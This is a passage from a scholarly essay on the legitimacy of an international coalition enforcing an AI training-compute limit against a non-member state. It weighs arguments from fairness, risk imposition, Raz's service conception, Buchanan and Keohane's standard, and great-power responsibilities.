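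George Klosko replied that entertainment is a poor model for what governments provide. In *The Principle of Fairness and Political Obligation* (1992) he distinguished goods that people can do without from indispensable ones, such as physical security, which everyone needs whatever else they want. If a scheme provides an indispensable good that is worth its costs, and distributes the burdens fairly, those who receive the good owe their share even though they never asked for it. Protection from death in a global catastrophe is as indispensable as any good, so this part of Klosko's argument fits AI safety very well, but his other two conditions are harder to meet. Whether the limit is worth its costs depends on the size of the danger, which is disputed. And the burdens are not obviously fair when countries that already have powerful models keep them while newcomers are forbidden to build their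 own.

A. John Simmons argued in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979) that a person must accept a benefit, not merely receive it, before fairness obliges him to contribute. In his example, a man refuses to help dig the neighbourhood well and then secretly draws water from it at night. He has accepted the benefit, so he owes his share of the digging. Someone who receives a benefit that he cannot avoid has accepted it only if he knows that it comes from others' cooperation and thinks it worth the contribution they ask of him. Simmons defended this view against Klosko, and it seems right about N. If N must support the limit because everyone's survival is at stake, its duty comes from the danger to other people and hardly depends on what N has received.

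N's beliefs further weaken the charge of free riding. Its scientists consider the run nearly harmless, and N would be content for every other country to train models of the same size. N is like a fisherman who thinks the sea is full of fish and urges everyone to go out daily. He may be badly wrong about the fish, but he is not exploiting his neighbours' restraint.

### Whether states can owe fair play

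Simmons doubted that citizens normally accept the benefits of their legal system, or even that a modern state is a cooperative scheme. Lefkowitz (2011), in *The Principle of Fairness and States’ Duty to Obey International Law*, argues that these doubts do not apply to relations between states. International law depends on states' cooperation much more visibly than national law depends on citizens' cooperation. Governments can judge whether they gain more from other states' compliance than they lose by complying themselves, and they can object to an emerging rule before it binds them. Lefkowitz concludes that many states have accepted the benefits of international law and so have a duty of fair play to obey it. He adds that the smallest diplomatic services may struggle to follow and contest every new rule.

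The argument from fairness should be applied to states with caution. Legal personality does not obviously make a state a moral person, as Lefkowitz concedes. A state's officials also have to accept benefits on its behalf. If N is a dictatorship, it is hard to see why its ruler's acceptance should oblige its people to give anything in return, so in their case the argument from fairness is no stronger than the argument from consent.

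On Lefkowitz's account, even democratic N has no duty of fair play, because it sincerely rejects the bargain. Someone who benefits from a scheme but sincerely believes it is not worth the burdens has no such duty, even if others find his belief nearly inexplicable, because he is "perfectly willing to have the scheme collapse". Lefkowitz also denies that anyone can owe a fair share of an unjust enterprise, since a mafioso does not acquire a duty to murder when his turn comes. If the bargain's terms are unfair, N has no duty for that reason too.

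The principle does apply to some states. A government that publicly supports the limit, urges others to observe it and secretly trains above it is clearly a free rider. Lefkowitz thinks a state may also acquire a moral duty without signing, if it tries to obtain benefits that a treaty reserves for members. A country that used a front company to get the coalition's supervised computing time would be in much the same position as the man at the well. The MIRI team make a milder complaint, that even harmless outsiders cost the coalition money because it has to monitor them. A rich country that welcomes the monitoring and pays nothing towards it may well owe a contribution. The coalition could then justifiably bill that country and perhaps withhold some favours, but it could hardly justify an attack.

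Economic theory gives another reason to doubt that N is free riding. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, predicted that people would free ride least on weakest-link goods and most on best-shot ones, and experiments in which participants contributed one after another strongly confirmed this. A dyke is a weakest-link good, because someone who neglects his own stretch floods himself along with his neighbors. At the powers' figure of 1%, N's run would carry 200,000 expected deaths among its own 20 million people. A government that believed this and went ahead would be extremely reckless, but it would not be free riding. N more likely doesn't believe the figure.

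### Imposing a risk

If a tenant keeps dynamite in his flat, his neighbours may have it removed without showing that he benefits from their own restraint or belongs to the residents' association. A hermit who had never gained anything from others would also have to give up the dynamite. This is a better model for the case against N. The powers can drop the claim that N must contribute to a common good and say only that N may not endanger other people.

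Lefkowitz allows for this argument. He writes that if refusing to cooperate necessarily violates other people's basic rights, the duty to cooperate comes from those rights and binds even those who never receive the scheme's benefits. N's honest disagreement would then no longer exempt it, just as a sincere belief that dynamite is harmless does not entitle the tenant to keep it.

In exchange, the powers must show that N's run poses a real, wrongful and sufficiently grave risk. To show that the risk is real, they need evidence about what this run could do. The draft agreement's presumption that every unauthorised run aims at superintelligence cannot replace that evidence, and the powers cannot settle their dispute with N's scientists by repeating their own estimate.

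It is harder to settle whether the risk is wrongful, because people put one another at risk all the time. George Fletcher, in "Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory" (1972), explained much of accident law by asking whether risks are reciprocal. Motorists endanger one another about equally, and all benefit from being allowed to drive. A company that blasts rock beside a village exposes the villagers to more danger than they impose on it. N's run looks much more like the blasting, because most countries train nothing of comparable size and N would keep most of the gains.

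N's scientists might answer that the risk they estimate is small enough for anyone to tolerate. At 0.001%, each person in the world faces a one in 100,000 chance of dying from the run. About 1,600 people a year die on the roads in Great Britain, or between two and three in every 100,000. N is therefore asking foreigners to bear a smaller individual risk than the British accept every year in order to drive. But road deaths happen separately and leave everyone else alive, whereas N's run would endanger everyone at once. Many people would consider that much worse even if the expected number of deaths were the same. N would also need to explain what foreigners get in return for the risk.

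Finally, the risk must be grave enough to justify the particular response. A danger that justifies refusing to sell chips to N may not justify killing the technicians who run N's data centre. Whether those technicians are liable to attack needs a separate argument.

This reasoning applies to strong and weak states alike. American and Chinese companies trained most of the models that have already passed the proposed threshold. If training such models wrongly endangers the world, N had a complaint against both powers long before they had one against N. The draft agreement partly answers this complaint by binding its members to the same limit. But it authorises only members to take protective action, whereas the argument from risk would permit any endangered state to do so. On the same evidence, N would have just as much right to disable a data centre in Nevada, though it lacks the means. Likewise,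 if the Technical Body made an exception for an American company to train a large medical model, N could demand the same proof of safety that the powers demand from N.

Risk alone justifies less than the coalition wants. The coalition wants nobody to train above 10^24 FLOP without permission. Such a clear line is useful, although it would also cover many harmless runs. The police may fine a driver for speeding on an empty road at night, even though he endangers nobody, because a legislature with authority over him set the limit. The powers need a reason to think they have similar authority over N.

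### Acting alone for everyone

International lawyers have argued about this in terms of public goods since around 2000. Many thought that states were failing to provide such goods by consent, and expected international law to turn to majority voting and stronger institutions. Krisch (2014), in *The Decay of Consent*, checked that expectation against antitrust, climate change and the financing of terrorism. He found that international law still depended largely on consent, but that governments increasingly bypassed it through informal bodies and unilateral measures, which relied less on consent and were often strongly hierarchical.

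The Financial Action Task Force is a good example of what he describes. A group of mostly rich governments founded it in 1989 to combat money laundering. In 2000 it began publishing a list of uncooperative countries and territories and urged banks to be cautious in doing business with them. None of the places on that first list was a member. No treaty obliged them to follow the group's recommendations, but many changed their laws.

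This is evidence of how powerful states behave when consent is inconvenient, but it does not show that they have a right to behave that way. Krisch has some sympathy with the moral case against consent but considers it one-sided, because it leaves out who should decide. His findings should also worry anyone who hopes that less consent will mean more democracy between states. In the areas he studied, it more often meant that strong governments decided for weak ones.

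Ganesh (2017), in *Unilateral Jurisdiction to Provide Global Public Goods*, morally defends states that act alone to provide such goods. The defence rests on Kant's idea of freedom, which means not being subject to another person's will. Ganesh argues that a state exists to secure that freedom for its people. If it could act only when every other state agreed, its people's freedom would depend on foreigners' choices. It may therefore regulate conduct abroad when this is necessary, and foreign states must cooperate. Other scholars had justified such action by the welfare it brings. Eyal Benvenisti, for instance, treats governments as trustees of humanity as a whole, who must consider foreigners as well as their own citizens.

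On this view, the regulating state does not have to prove harm. Friends who play football on a highway commit a public nuisance even if, by luck, no car comes. Ganesh also compares precaution with the traditional law of libel, under which the plaintiff does not have to prove that an insult damaged her, but the defendant has to prove that it was true. If the same rule applied to AI, N would have to show that its run is safe. The coalition would then have much of the authority that the argument from risk does not justify, including a reason to forbid some runs that would have done no harm.

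In one trade dispute, a powerful state was allowed to put pressure on others for a common good once it had consulted them and let them use their own methods. From 1989 an American law banned imports of shrimp from countries whose boats did not protect sea turtles from drowning in their nets. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained, and in 1998 the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body found the ban incompatible with trade rules. It objected mainly to how the United States applied the ban, since the United States had negotiated seriously with only some countries and had demanded essentially its own programme from everyone. The United States then offered the complainants talks and agreed to accept comparable programmes, and in 2001 the Appellate Body let the revised measure stand. Ganesh's description of the measure as "ultimately scuppered" omits this later ruling.

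The European Union had less success with aviation. A 2008 directive made airlines account for the carbon emissions of every flight into or out of the EU, including the part over other countries and the open sea. The EU's own Court of Justice upheld the directive in 2011, but twenty-three countries threatened retaliation, and the United States passed a law to stop its airlines from complying. The EU then shelved the requirement for intercontinental flights. It retreated because its opponents were strong, not because its legal or moral case had weakened. N could not expect the coalition to retreat for the same reason.

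Both measures attached conditions to something the enforcer controlled, either access to its market or its airports. Refusing to export chips to N is similar, but neither case supports destroying a data centre inside N. A closer precedent for reaching into another country is a 2014 Singaporean law that makes companies liable for forest fires in Indonesia that send smoke over Singapore. Even that law works through lawsuits and fines rather than force. It also shows that small states can use this kind of argument against the conduct of larger neighbours.

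Ganesh's permission comes with demanding conditions. A measure must secure people's freedom, not merely promote something valuable, so no state may tax foreigners to give them an opera house. It must also impose no greater burden than necessary. This condition counts against the restrictions on ordinary chips. It also counts in favour of recognising N's own licensing system if that is equally safe, just as the aviation directive provided for adjusting the EU's scheme to equivalent foreign ones. Most importantly, the enforcing state must let an international court hear challenges to its actions, because nobody is obliged to trust that it is acting in good faith.

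The coalition would currently fail this last condition. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in the 1980s, during its dispute with Nicaragua, and China does not accept it either. Both could accept it for disputes under this one agreement, and lack of time would not be a good reason to refuse. Ukraine brought a case against Russia on 26 February 2022, and on 16 March the court ordered Russia to suspend its invasion. Russia ignored the order, but a hearing that quick would fit within N's two-month run, before anyone attacked.

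Without a court, Ganesh's argument works about as well for N as against it. He objects to leaving people at the mercy of distant strangers, and N's people are at the mercy of the Executive Council just as the world's people are at the mercy of N's engineers.

### What the enforcers owe in return

Ganesh argues that a government that claims authority over people abroad must respect their human rights as it would its own citizens'. He cites a case in which savers in Zagreb could not withdraw their money because a Slovenian law had frozen accounts at a Slovenian bank's Croatian branch. In 2004 a chamber of the European Court of Human Rights found that Slovenia could be responsible for the law's effects in Croatia. The MIRI team want researchers who cross the coalition's red lines to risk arrest even if they have moved to a non-member country. If the coalition claims that authority over an engineer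 in N, it owes her at least a fair trial.

Whether it also owes N money depends on how we see the forbidden run. A government that takes a farmer's land for a reservoir pays him, because he did nothing wrong and the public benefits, but it pays nothing to a factory it orders to stop poisoning a river. N's run is like the factory in that it puts foreigners at risk without their consent, and like the farm in that, even on the powers' own estimate, there is a 99% chance that it would have done no harm.

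Nozick, who made N's best reply to the argument from fairness, also gives the most useful account of what the powers would owe. He thought people could ban a risky activity before it hurt anyone if they compensated those whom the ban disadvantaged. His example is a man with epilepsy who is forbidden to drive because he might have a seizure at the wheel. The ban makes drivers and pedestrians safer, so they should help pay for his taxis, but they need not pay whatever price he could have demanded for giving up his car. Nozick also thought that no one owed compensation for a ban on playing Russian roulette with unwilling strangers.

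On this account, the coalition would owe N less than the profits N hoped to make. If no country may train above the limit, N loses only what every other country loses. N is at a particular disadvantage, though, because American and Chinese companies already own powerful models while N has to do without. The coalition should therefore give N's hospitals and universities safe access to comparable systems, and pay for any lawfully bought chips it seizes. If the training run later proves to have been harmless, N's claim for the damage done by sabotage or an attack becomes much larger.

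Countries have shared such costs before. In 1990 the parties to the Montreal Protocol set up a fund to help developing countries replace ozone-depleting chemicals, and it has since spent billions of dollars. The MIRI team similarly propose access to the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial uses, along with technical help and cost-sharing for poorer countries. But both offers are only for members, while the draft agreement would make outsiders obey the limit too.

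The coalition would then be rewarding countries for joining with something it may already owe to every country it restrains. It has good reason to insist on inspectors wherever N uses advanced chips, because supervision makes the access safe. It has much less reason to insist that N also accept the Executive Council's authority.

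## Judging enforcers by their results and their conduct

If the Executive Council has authority over N, that authority might come from doing its job well, and probably doesn't come from N's consent or any debt N owes. Pilots, for example, obey air traffic controllers mainly because planes would otherwise collide, and few pilots care who appointed the controllers.

On the simplest theory of this kind, only outcomes matter, and the right to rule belongs to whoever would rule with the best results. By the powers' figures, stopping N's training run prevents 80 million expected deaths, so the theory seems to support stopping it. But it would also justify threatening the engineers' children if that worked better than sanctions. It would make authority unstable too, since the Council would lose its right to rule as soon as another body could run the inspections slightly better. And it gives N no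 reason to obey the Council as such. N should do whatever has the best results, and its scientists think that means training the model.

### Authority as a service

Joseph Raz's service conception, set out in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), better explains why anyone should obey. On his view, a person is under an authority if she is likely to act better on the reasons she already has by following its directives than by relying on her own judgement. A skier, for example, already has a reason to avoid avalanches. If she is more likely to avoid them by obeying a warden's closures than by judging the snow herself, the warden has authority over where she skis. She should then let the closure replace her own judgement of the slope, because reconsidering it each time would bring back the mistakes the warden is there to prevent.

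N already has a reason not to endanger eight billion people. On this view, the Council has authority over N if N would act better on that reason by keeping to the Council's limit than by trusting its own scientists. N's government wants the model, so its scientists may be under pressure to call it safe, and the Council's inspectors would see training runs in many countries. But a limit of 10^24 FLOP is crude, and N's scientists know this particular model.

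A common rule can be useful even if the body that makes it is a mediocre judge. Suppose 20 states each assess their own projects, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly passing a dangerous one. The chance that at least one does so is 64%. A Council that made a single decision for all of them and was wrong 10% of the time would be a worse judge than any of the 20 states, but the world would be much safer under it.

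This does not quite give the Council authority over N, because Raz's test applies to each subject separately. He thought that an expert pharmacologist might not be under the government's authority on drug safety, even though her neighbours are. John Tasioulas, who applies the service conception to international law in "The Legitimacy of International Law" (2010), accepts a similar consequence for states. International law binds a state if the state would act better on its reasons by treating the law as binding, and states differ in what they know and how well they govern themselves. The Council might therefore have authority over a country with no AI experts and none over a country with excellent regulators. Choe (2012), in *Just International Normative Structure*, calls this the problem of exceptionalism. It is especially awkward here because the United States and China have the most AI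 experts and so could most easily claim to be exempt. A defender can answer that even an expert state has some reasons, such as the need to reassure its rivals, that it can act on only under a common rule.

Raz later added that an authority is legitimate only in matters where getting the right answer is more important than deciding for oneself. A woman might find a better husband by obeying a matchmaking agency, but it matters more that she chooses for herself. Under this condition, the Council could have authority over the risk that N imposes on foreigners, but it would have none over how N's hospitals use the AI they already have, however wise its advice.

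Stephen Darwall objects that being a better judge does not give anyone a right to command. Someone who would save more for retirement by following a financial expert's instructions has no duty to obey the expert. The objection has less force when a mistake would hurt other people. Even then, as with Estlund's normative consent, other bodies might pass the test equally well, so the test does not single out the Council.

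In *Tying Legitimacy to Political Power*, Scherz discusses a related complaint, that the service conception overlooks the value of fair procedures. Some of Raz's defenders reply that fairness can be among the reasons an authority helps us act on. Scherz thinks this may be right but makes the theory too vague to use, because we then need to know which reasons count. If N has a strong reason to insist on a fair process, a Council of two might fail Raz's test even if it is never wrong about AI.

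### A standard between consent and world democracy

Buchanan and Keohane give a more specific list of what to look for. They think we need judgements of legitimacy because people who disagree about justice still have to decide which institutions to support. Nearly everyone may agree that world trade needs rules, but if each government supports only the institution it considers most just, there will be no rules. The standard for legitimacy must therefore be less demanding than justice, while still ruling out extremely unjust institutions. They add that progress towards justice needs working institutions, so supporting only those that are already just would be self-defeating.

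Buchanan and Keohane's standard for global institutions combines the consent of democratic states with tests of an institution's conduct and results, and requires the institution to be open enough for outsiders to check both. They reject state consent as the whole standard, mainly because so many governments do not represent their people. They also reject the view that global institutions must be as democratic as a good state, because there is no world electorate and no worldwide public that debates common problems. A federation of today's states would have the same defect as state consent, since many of them are dictatorships. Even elections would not be enough without a free press and checks on officials. Buchanan and Keohane still want to preserve some of what makes democracy valuable, including equal concern for everyone's basic interests and decisions that people reach by public argument.

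The Council does not exist yet, so nobody can judge it by its conduct. But the draft agreement gives some idea of how it would perform.

**Consent of democratic states.** The standard requires continuing agreement from democracies that respect rights, though not from every one. Buchanan and Keohane suggest that states might periodically reaffirm the treaty. No government has signed the draft, so there is no evidence of consent. Scher and colleagues expect other countries to join once they understand the risks, and mention economic sanctions where stronger incentives are needed. Signatures obtained through sanctions would be weak evidence of support. A vote every five years on whether to continue would be much stronger evidence, as long as countries could leave without remaining exposed to attack.

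**Minimal moral acceptability** requires that an institution not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, which include physical security, liberty and subsistence. The ban on research probably does not violate any of these, although locking up a researcher without trial would. An attack on a data centre is harder to classify. When Buchanan and Keohane wrote "persist", they had in mind organisations whose abuses are failures of policy, whereas the draft authorises attacks in advance. If the people inside have done nothing to lose their right to life, even one such attack is a grave violation. Scher and colleagues concede that their plan creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, but they think the current path is worse because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. That comparison would not excuse actual abuses by the coalition.

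**Institutional integrity** requires that an institution's conduct not differ grossly from its stated goals and procedures. In the 1990s, according to research by Randall Stone that Buchanan and Keohane cite, the International Monetary Fund relaxed its lending conditions for countries with rich and powerful patrons. The Council would fail in the same way if it granted exceptions to its members' allies and refused them to everyone else. The Council has no record to examine, but Buchanan and Keohane also presume an institution illegitimate if its procedures predictably defeat its purpose. The Council is supposed to stop dangerous AI everywhere, yet it could not formally act against either founder without that founder's vote. The draft would still allow China to attack an American project on its own authority, or the United States to attack a Chinese one, but a procedure that relies on one nuclear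 power bombing another is unlikely to serve the Council's purpose well.

**Accountability and transparency.** To hold an institution to account, people need standards to judge it by, information about what it does, and some way to penalise it. It also matters who can do this, since the World Bank was highly accountable to its biggest donors, which did little for the people its rules affected. Buchanan and Keohane therefore want outsiders such as journalists and campaign groups to have enough information to challenge an institution's goals as well as its performance. They compare an institution that withholds this information to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic look at the car, which gives the buyer reason to assume the worst.

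The Council could not be fully open. Buchanan and Keohane prefer too much openness to too little, because public discussion can correct the harm that openness does. But discussion could not undo the harm of publishing a training method that evades the Council's inspections. A panel of experts from countries without a seat on the Council could review the secret evidence and report whether it supports the Council's claims.

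It might be hard to find such experts. Scher and colleagues want to restrict research that, by their estimate, only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do. Those same people are best able to judge whether the Council's warnings are sound. The draft would restrict research that endangers verification as well as research that advances AI. An honest critic might need to publish a study of how to hide a training run from inspectors, and the draft could well forbid it. Scher and colleagues intend the restrictions to be narrow, but the Council would have some say in how narrow they are, and it has an interest in its own reputation.

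**Openness to revision.** Outsiders must also be able to challenge the terms of accountability, including who may hold the institution to account and for what. Under the draft, other parties can propose changes, but only the Council can adopt them. Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions for lifting the limit, such as a years-long record of solving problems in controlling AI, but leave the details open. Without firmer conditions, the Council would decide when it was no longer needed.

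### Better than what?

The last part of the standard is comparative benefit. An institution's legitimacy is in doubt if a feasible alternative would do significantly better without an excessively burdensome transition or serious injustice. In *Governance and Legitimacy*, Keohane (2007) says we must always ask "as compared to what?" and ranks comparative benefit and minimal moral acceptability above the other parts of the standard.

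The Council's defenders compare it with having no limit, but there are other alternatives. The United States and China could stop their own projects and leave everyone else alone. They could also negotiate a treaty that gives other countries a real share in decisions, though this would take longer.

Some invented numbers illustrate how much this choice matters. Suppose unrestrained AI development carries a 1% risk of catastrophe each year. A pause by the two powers would remove that risk for two years, until others catch up. The Council would reduce it to 0.2% a year, the risk from hidden projects, but add 0.1% a year from wars its enforcement might cause. An inclusive treaty would leave the same 0.2% risk and cause no wars.

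| Arrangement | Risk of catastrophe over ten years |
|---|---|
| No limit | 9.6% |
| Two-power pause, with no limit on others | 7.7% |
| Council enforces the limit throughout | 3.0% |
| Two-power pause, then an inclusive treaty after three years | 2.4% |
| Two-power pause, then an inclusive treaty after four years | 3.2% |
| Council enforces the limit for four years, then an inclusive treaty | 2.4% |

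The Council does much better than no limit and better than an unenforced pause. It does worse than a treaty that arrives after three years and slightly better than one that arrives after four. A Council that hands over to an inclusive treaty does better than a permanent Council. On these numbers, comparative benefit supports the Council as a temporary measure but gives little support to a Council that never has more than two members, a possibility MIRI leaves open.

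But if N's scientists are right that the unrestrained risk is 0.001% a year, the wars the Council might cause would be a hundred times more dangerous than the AI it was meant to stop, and having no limit would be the safest of these arrangements.

Scherz argues that we should count only clearly feasible alternatives, meaning those that someone could very probably bring about within a given time. Otherwise people might abandon a useful institution for a better one that never arrives. The powers may object that an inclusive treaty fails this test because it is unrealistic. But Scherz also points out that feasibility depends on who is acting and can change with what people do now. The American and Chinese governments could bring about an inclusive treaty more easily than any others. If it is infeasible only because they refuse to share power, its infeasibility does not excuse their refusal.

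Past institutions can also be evidence of what is feasible. Keohane argued that Robert Mugabe's government in Zimbabwe failed the test of comparative benefit because Mugabe had earlier governed the country much better. The Chemical Weapons Convention is similar evidence that an inclusive treaty is feasible. It has 193 member states, international inspectors and an executive council of 41 members that rotate by region. However, governments spent over a decade negotiating it, and it took more than four more years to enter into force. A similar delay over AI would be far longer than the three or four years in the table, so the example supports an inclusive treaty as a goal but not as a substitute for early action.

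Institutions get some credit for already existing, because replacing them causes confusion and expense. This doesn't apply to the Council, which governments would have to build from nothing. Adding seats or an independent reviewer would be relatively easy while they are building it.

### Benefit for whom?

Karlsson Schaffer complains that Buchanan and Keohane never say whose benefit counts. An institution that prevented irregular migration might suit governments in rich and poor countries alike and still harm the migrants. Whether the limit benefits N's people depends on the size of the risk. At 1%, stopping the run saves an expected 200,000 lives in N, so N's people gain along with everyone else. At 0.001%, it saves 200. If the model would have improved medical care enough to save 300 people in N, the limit leaves N's people worse off while the rest of the world gains. The coalition could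 not then justify the limit to them as a benefit to all, although it could still argue that they have no right to save themselves by endangering others.

He also complains, more generally, that Buchanan and Keohane treat political disagreements as if they were gaps in knowledge. They hope that better information and discussion will clarify what institutions should do, whereas he thinks people mostly disagree about ends. This seems a little unfair, because Buchanan and Keohane distinguish moral disagreement from uncertainty and do not promise that discussion will end moral disagreement. Much of the quarrel over N's run is about how dangerous the run is, which is a factual question that access to the Council's evidence would help answer. But no amount of evidence would show how many votes India should have, or whether medical research should come before military research when the coalition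 allocates its computers, so those questions would need a vote even if the Council were transparent.

Karlsson Schaffer also objects that the list of basic rights depends on the agreement of a few philosophers. A defender of the list could base it on treaties instead, but neither founder of the Council has ratified both of the main ones. The United States has ratified the UN covenant on civil and political rights but not the one on economic and social rights, and China has done the reverse.

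### More power, higher demands

Scherz thinks that an international institution should have to meet stricter standards to be legitimate as it gains power, because rules shape what people can do with their lives and citizens ordinarily control those rules through their own state. She measures an institution's power by how many issues it covers, how important they are, whether its rules apply directly or only after states adopt them, and how much it affects people in practice. The International Telecommunication Union mostly coordinates technical matters, so it needs to do little more than respect human rights, be open about its work and keep the general support of democracies. A more influential institution must also ensure that its rules do not undermine human rights, and let the people affected be heard and contest decisions. The most powerful institutions, such as the European Union, must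 protect human rights almost as a state must, and share decisions with democratic states and individuals.

The Council would regulate only one technology, but its decisions could affect everyone's survival. Formally, its rules would reach most companies through their own governments, but Scherz counts a rule as directly applicable in practice if a state finds it almost impossible not to comply, as a state facing air strikes would. The Council therefore belongs in her highest category, and as drafted it would fail the requirements for participation and representation. She leaves open exactly what an institution with both democratic and non-democratic members would have to do to pass.

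Scherz demands more of an institution as its power grows, which conflicts with part of Buchanan and Keohane's 2006 standard. They allow that an institution may be legitimate despite failing one or two tests if there is no feasible alternative, if life without any institution would be "sufficiently grim", and if the institution has the means and the will to correct its faults. They are prepared to overlook more when the danger is graver. With catastrophic AI risks, a graver danger also takes more power to prevent, so Scherz would hold an enforcer to a higher standard in the same cases where Buchanan and Keohane would accept a lower one.

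Scherz's view may seem perverse, since it makes legitimacy hardest to achieve where the world most needs an effective institution. She could reply that the Council need not have so much power. If it gave up the authority to order attacks and left inspections to national regulators, it would have to meet less demanding requirements.

The exception for grim alternatives is also narrow. An emergency can excuse a council for lacking elected representatives when elections would take years to arrange, but not for refusing to publish its reasons or hear N's scientists, since either would take only days. The exception applies only to institutions that intend to correct their faults, so a council that planned to remain at two members would not qualify.

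### Hearings and separate jobs

Choe thinks the 2006 standard describes good governance rather than legitimacy, and gives us no clear way to tell whether an institution is legitimate. The standard also omits fair dealing and impartial review. Laws in the United States protect a poor customer who borrows from a local bank against discrimination and predatory terms, but a poor country that borrows from the World Bank has no comparable protection. Choe would require a legitimate institution to comply substantially with basic human rights, due process and formal equality (treating like cases alike). It must also be in good standing, which depends on its history, reputation and relationships.

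Requiring due process would greatly improve the draft. Like Ganesh's demand for an international court, it would let N answer the powers before an outside body, and formal equality would rule out easier terms for American companies. Article I commits the parties to a process for resolving disputes, meant to minimise unnecessary attacks, but N is not a party.

The rest of Choe's criticism is less convincing. People have less reason to obey an institution that does much worse than an available alternative, so comparative benefit matters a good deal to legitimacy. "Substantial" compliance is not a much clearer threshold than the one Choe criticises. Good standing could favour powerful states, because their reputations depend partly on who is afraid to criticise them.

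Eva Erman argues in "A Function-Sensitive Approach to the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance" (2020) that the requirements for legitimacy depend on an institution's function. Bodies that make binding rules need democratic authority, while those that carry out or monitor the rules may be judged by other values, such as impartiality and expertise. The Council would have several functions, since it would set the limit, overrule the technical staff who apply it, and review attacks by its own members. On Erman's approach, a broad assembly of states might set the limit, experts might assess N's run, and judges might review any attack. But technical and political choices are not always separate. Lowering the threshold from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP would decide which countries could have an AI industry, even if it looked like a technical correction. The assembly would have to keep control of changes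 that large.

### From trade rulings to air strikes

Buchanan and Keohane had bodies such as the World Trade Organization in mind, whose mistakes are fairly easy to undo. If that organisation rules wrongly against a country, the usual penalty is that the winner may raise tariffs on its goods. The country loses money, but outsiders have time to find the mistake and complain, the organisation can change its rules, and governments can lower the tariffs again. Much of the standard relies on such correction, which is why Buchanan and Keohane care so much about openness and revision. If the Council wrongly destroys N's data centre and kills the technicians, outsiders may also discover the mistake, and the Council may even reform itself, but neither would undo the deaths.

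Keohane has applied a version of the standard to more coercive kinds of rule. In 2007, he thought the United Nations should keep power in Kosovo until a local government could credibly protect the Serb minority. But he judged that American rule in Iraq could never be legitimate for Iraqis, and would guarantee an armed insurgency with brutality on both sides. A ruler whom people reject may have to use so much violence that its rule no longer benefits them, so popularity can affect legitimacy even though the two are different. The Council would face the same problem if it had to enforce the limit repeatedly against hostile populations.

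In his reply to Keohane, the political scientist Fritz Scharpf explains why global institutions can usually be held to lower standards than states. They depend on national governments to carry out their decisions. As a result, they rarely confront the affected people directly, and the governments provide a further check. Scharpf makes an exception for humanitarian interventions, which he holds to the same standards as governments. An attack on N would call for the same exception, because N's government would not be carrying out the Council's decision and could not soften or refuse it.

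The 2006 standard therefore suits the Council's decisions to withhold chips much better than its decisions to attack. If the Council wrongly refuses N a shipment of chips, it can send them later with compensation, so checking the decision afterwards may be good enough. A decision to attack has to be checked before anyone acts on it. Buchanan and Keohane made a separate proposal for preventive force in 2004, and a state that withholds chips under the 2006 standard would still need separate authority to bomb.

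## Special responsibilities of great powers and the equality of states

The United States and China might claim that separate authority because they are great powers. Great powers have often argued that they carry special responsibilities for international order and therefore need special rights. N can answer that it is the equal of any other state.

### What makes states equals

Sovereign equality is the principle that every state has the same legal status, whatever its size. The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel wrote in 1758 that a small republic is as much a sovereign state as the most powerful kingdom, just as a dwarf is as much a man as a giant. In 1825 the US Supreme Court ruled on the *Antelope*, a slave ship that an American cutter had captured. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that "Russia and Geneva have equal rights", and inferred that no nation can rightfully impose a rule on another.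 He concluded that the slave trade did not violate the law of nations, and the court returned some of the captives to Spanish claimants. Sovereign equality had also protected slave traders in the case of *Le Louis*.

Sovereign equality guarantees states equal legal standing, so every state can hold the same kinds of rights, bring the same kinds of legal claims and refuse to join a treaty. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, a country of about 50,000 people, took Britain, India and Pakistan to the International Court of Justice over nuclear disarmament. The court dismissed the cases on a preliminary point, but it applied the same rules it would have applied to a claim by Britain.

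States can have equal standing without equal influence. The United States has about a sixth of the votes in the International Monetary Fund, and because the most important decisions need 85% of the votes, it can block them on its own. States can also have unequal duties. The United States owes 22% of the UN's regular budget and the poorest members owe 0.001% each, yet every member has one vote in the General Assembly. Governments accepted these arrangements when they joined the two organizations.

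An AI agreement could likewise give Washington and Beijing more votes, or charge them more, without treating N as an inferior. But the draft agreement would let only its two founders amend it. That would give other states a lower standing, which needs a much better justification than giving them less influence.

### Why strong states may owe more

In *The Anarchical Society* (1977), Hedley Bull defined a great power partly by its military strength and partly by whether other states, as well as its own leaders and people, accept that it has special rights and duties. He therefore denied that Nazi Germany was properly a great power, although it was strong enough. In Bull's view, great powers contribute to order by managing their rivalry with one another and by using their dominance over other states. He soon doubted that the United States and the Soviet Union were doing this responsibly, and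 in 1980 he published an article about them called "The Great Irresponsibles?".

Mlada Bukovansky and five co-authors developed the idea in *Special Responsibilities* (2012), which studies nuclear proliferation, climate change and global finance. Because states are formally equal, no particular state has the job of solving a common problem, and being stronger doesn't give a state the right to be followed. States try to get round this by giving some states heavier responsibilities. On this account, other states have to agree to the allocation, so a government can't acquire a special responsibility just by announcing it.

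The moral case for giving great powers special responsibilities usually appeals to their capacity, their contribution to the danger, or the benefit they have received. Capacity is easy to establish for AI. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the UN's scientific panel on AI that roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers is in the United States and 15% is in China. Because so much of this computing power is on their territory, the two governments can do the most to reduce the danger by restraining their own companies. They can also best afford inspectors and safety research.

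Great powers' special responsibilities still don't give them a right to rule. The richest household in a village should pay most towards the fire engine, but it doesn't get to decide who may light a stove. Capacity is relevant to enforcement only once enforcement is permissible. If somebody may stop a drunk driver by force, it makes sense to send the strongest person present, though her strength isn't what makes the force permissible.

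The United States and China have also contributed most to the danger, since their companies built most of the largest models. Those companies can't easily plead ignorance. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, who heads the American developer Anthropic, told a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September that loss of control over AI was one of two major risks. In the climate convention of 1992, governments agreed that developed countries should take the lead, and noted that those countries had produced most past emissions. Similar reasoning would require the United States and China to stop first and to help pay for safety elsewhere. It is a poor argument for putting them in charge, because causing a danger doesn't qualify a state to regulate others.

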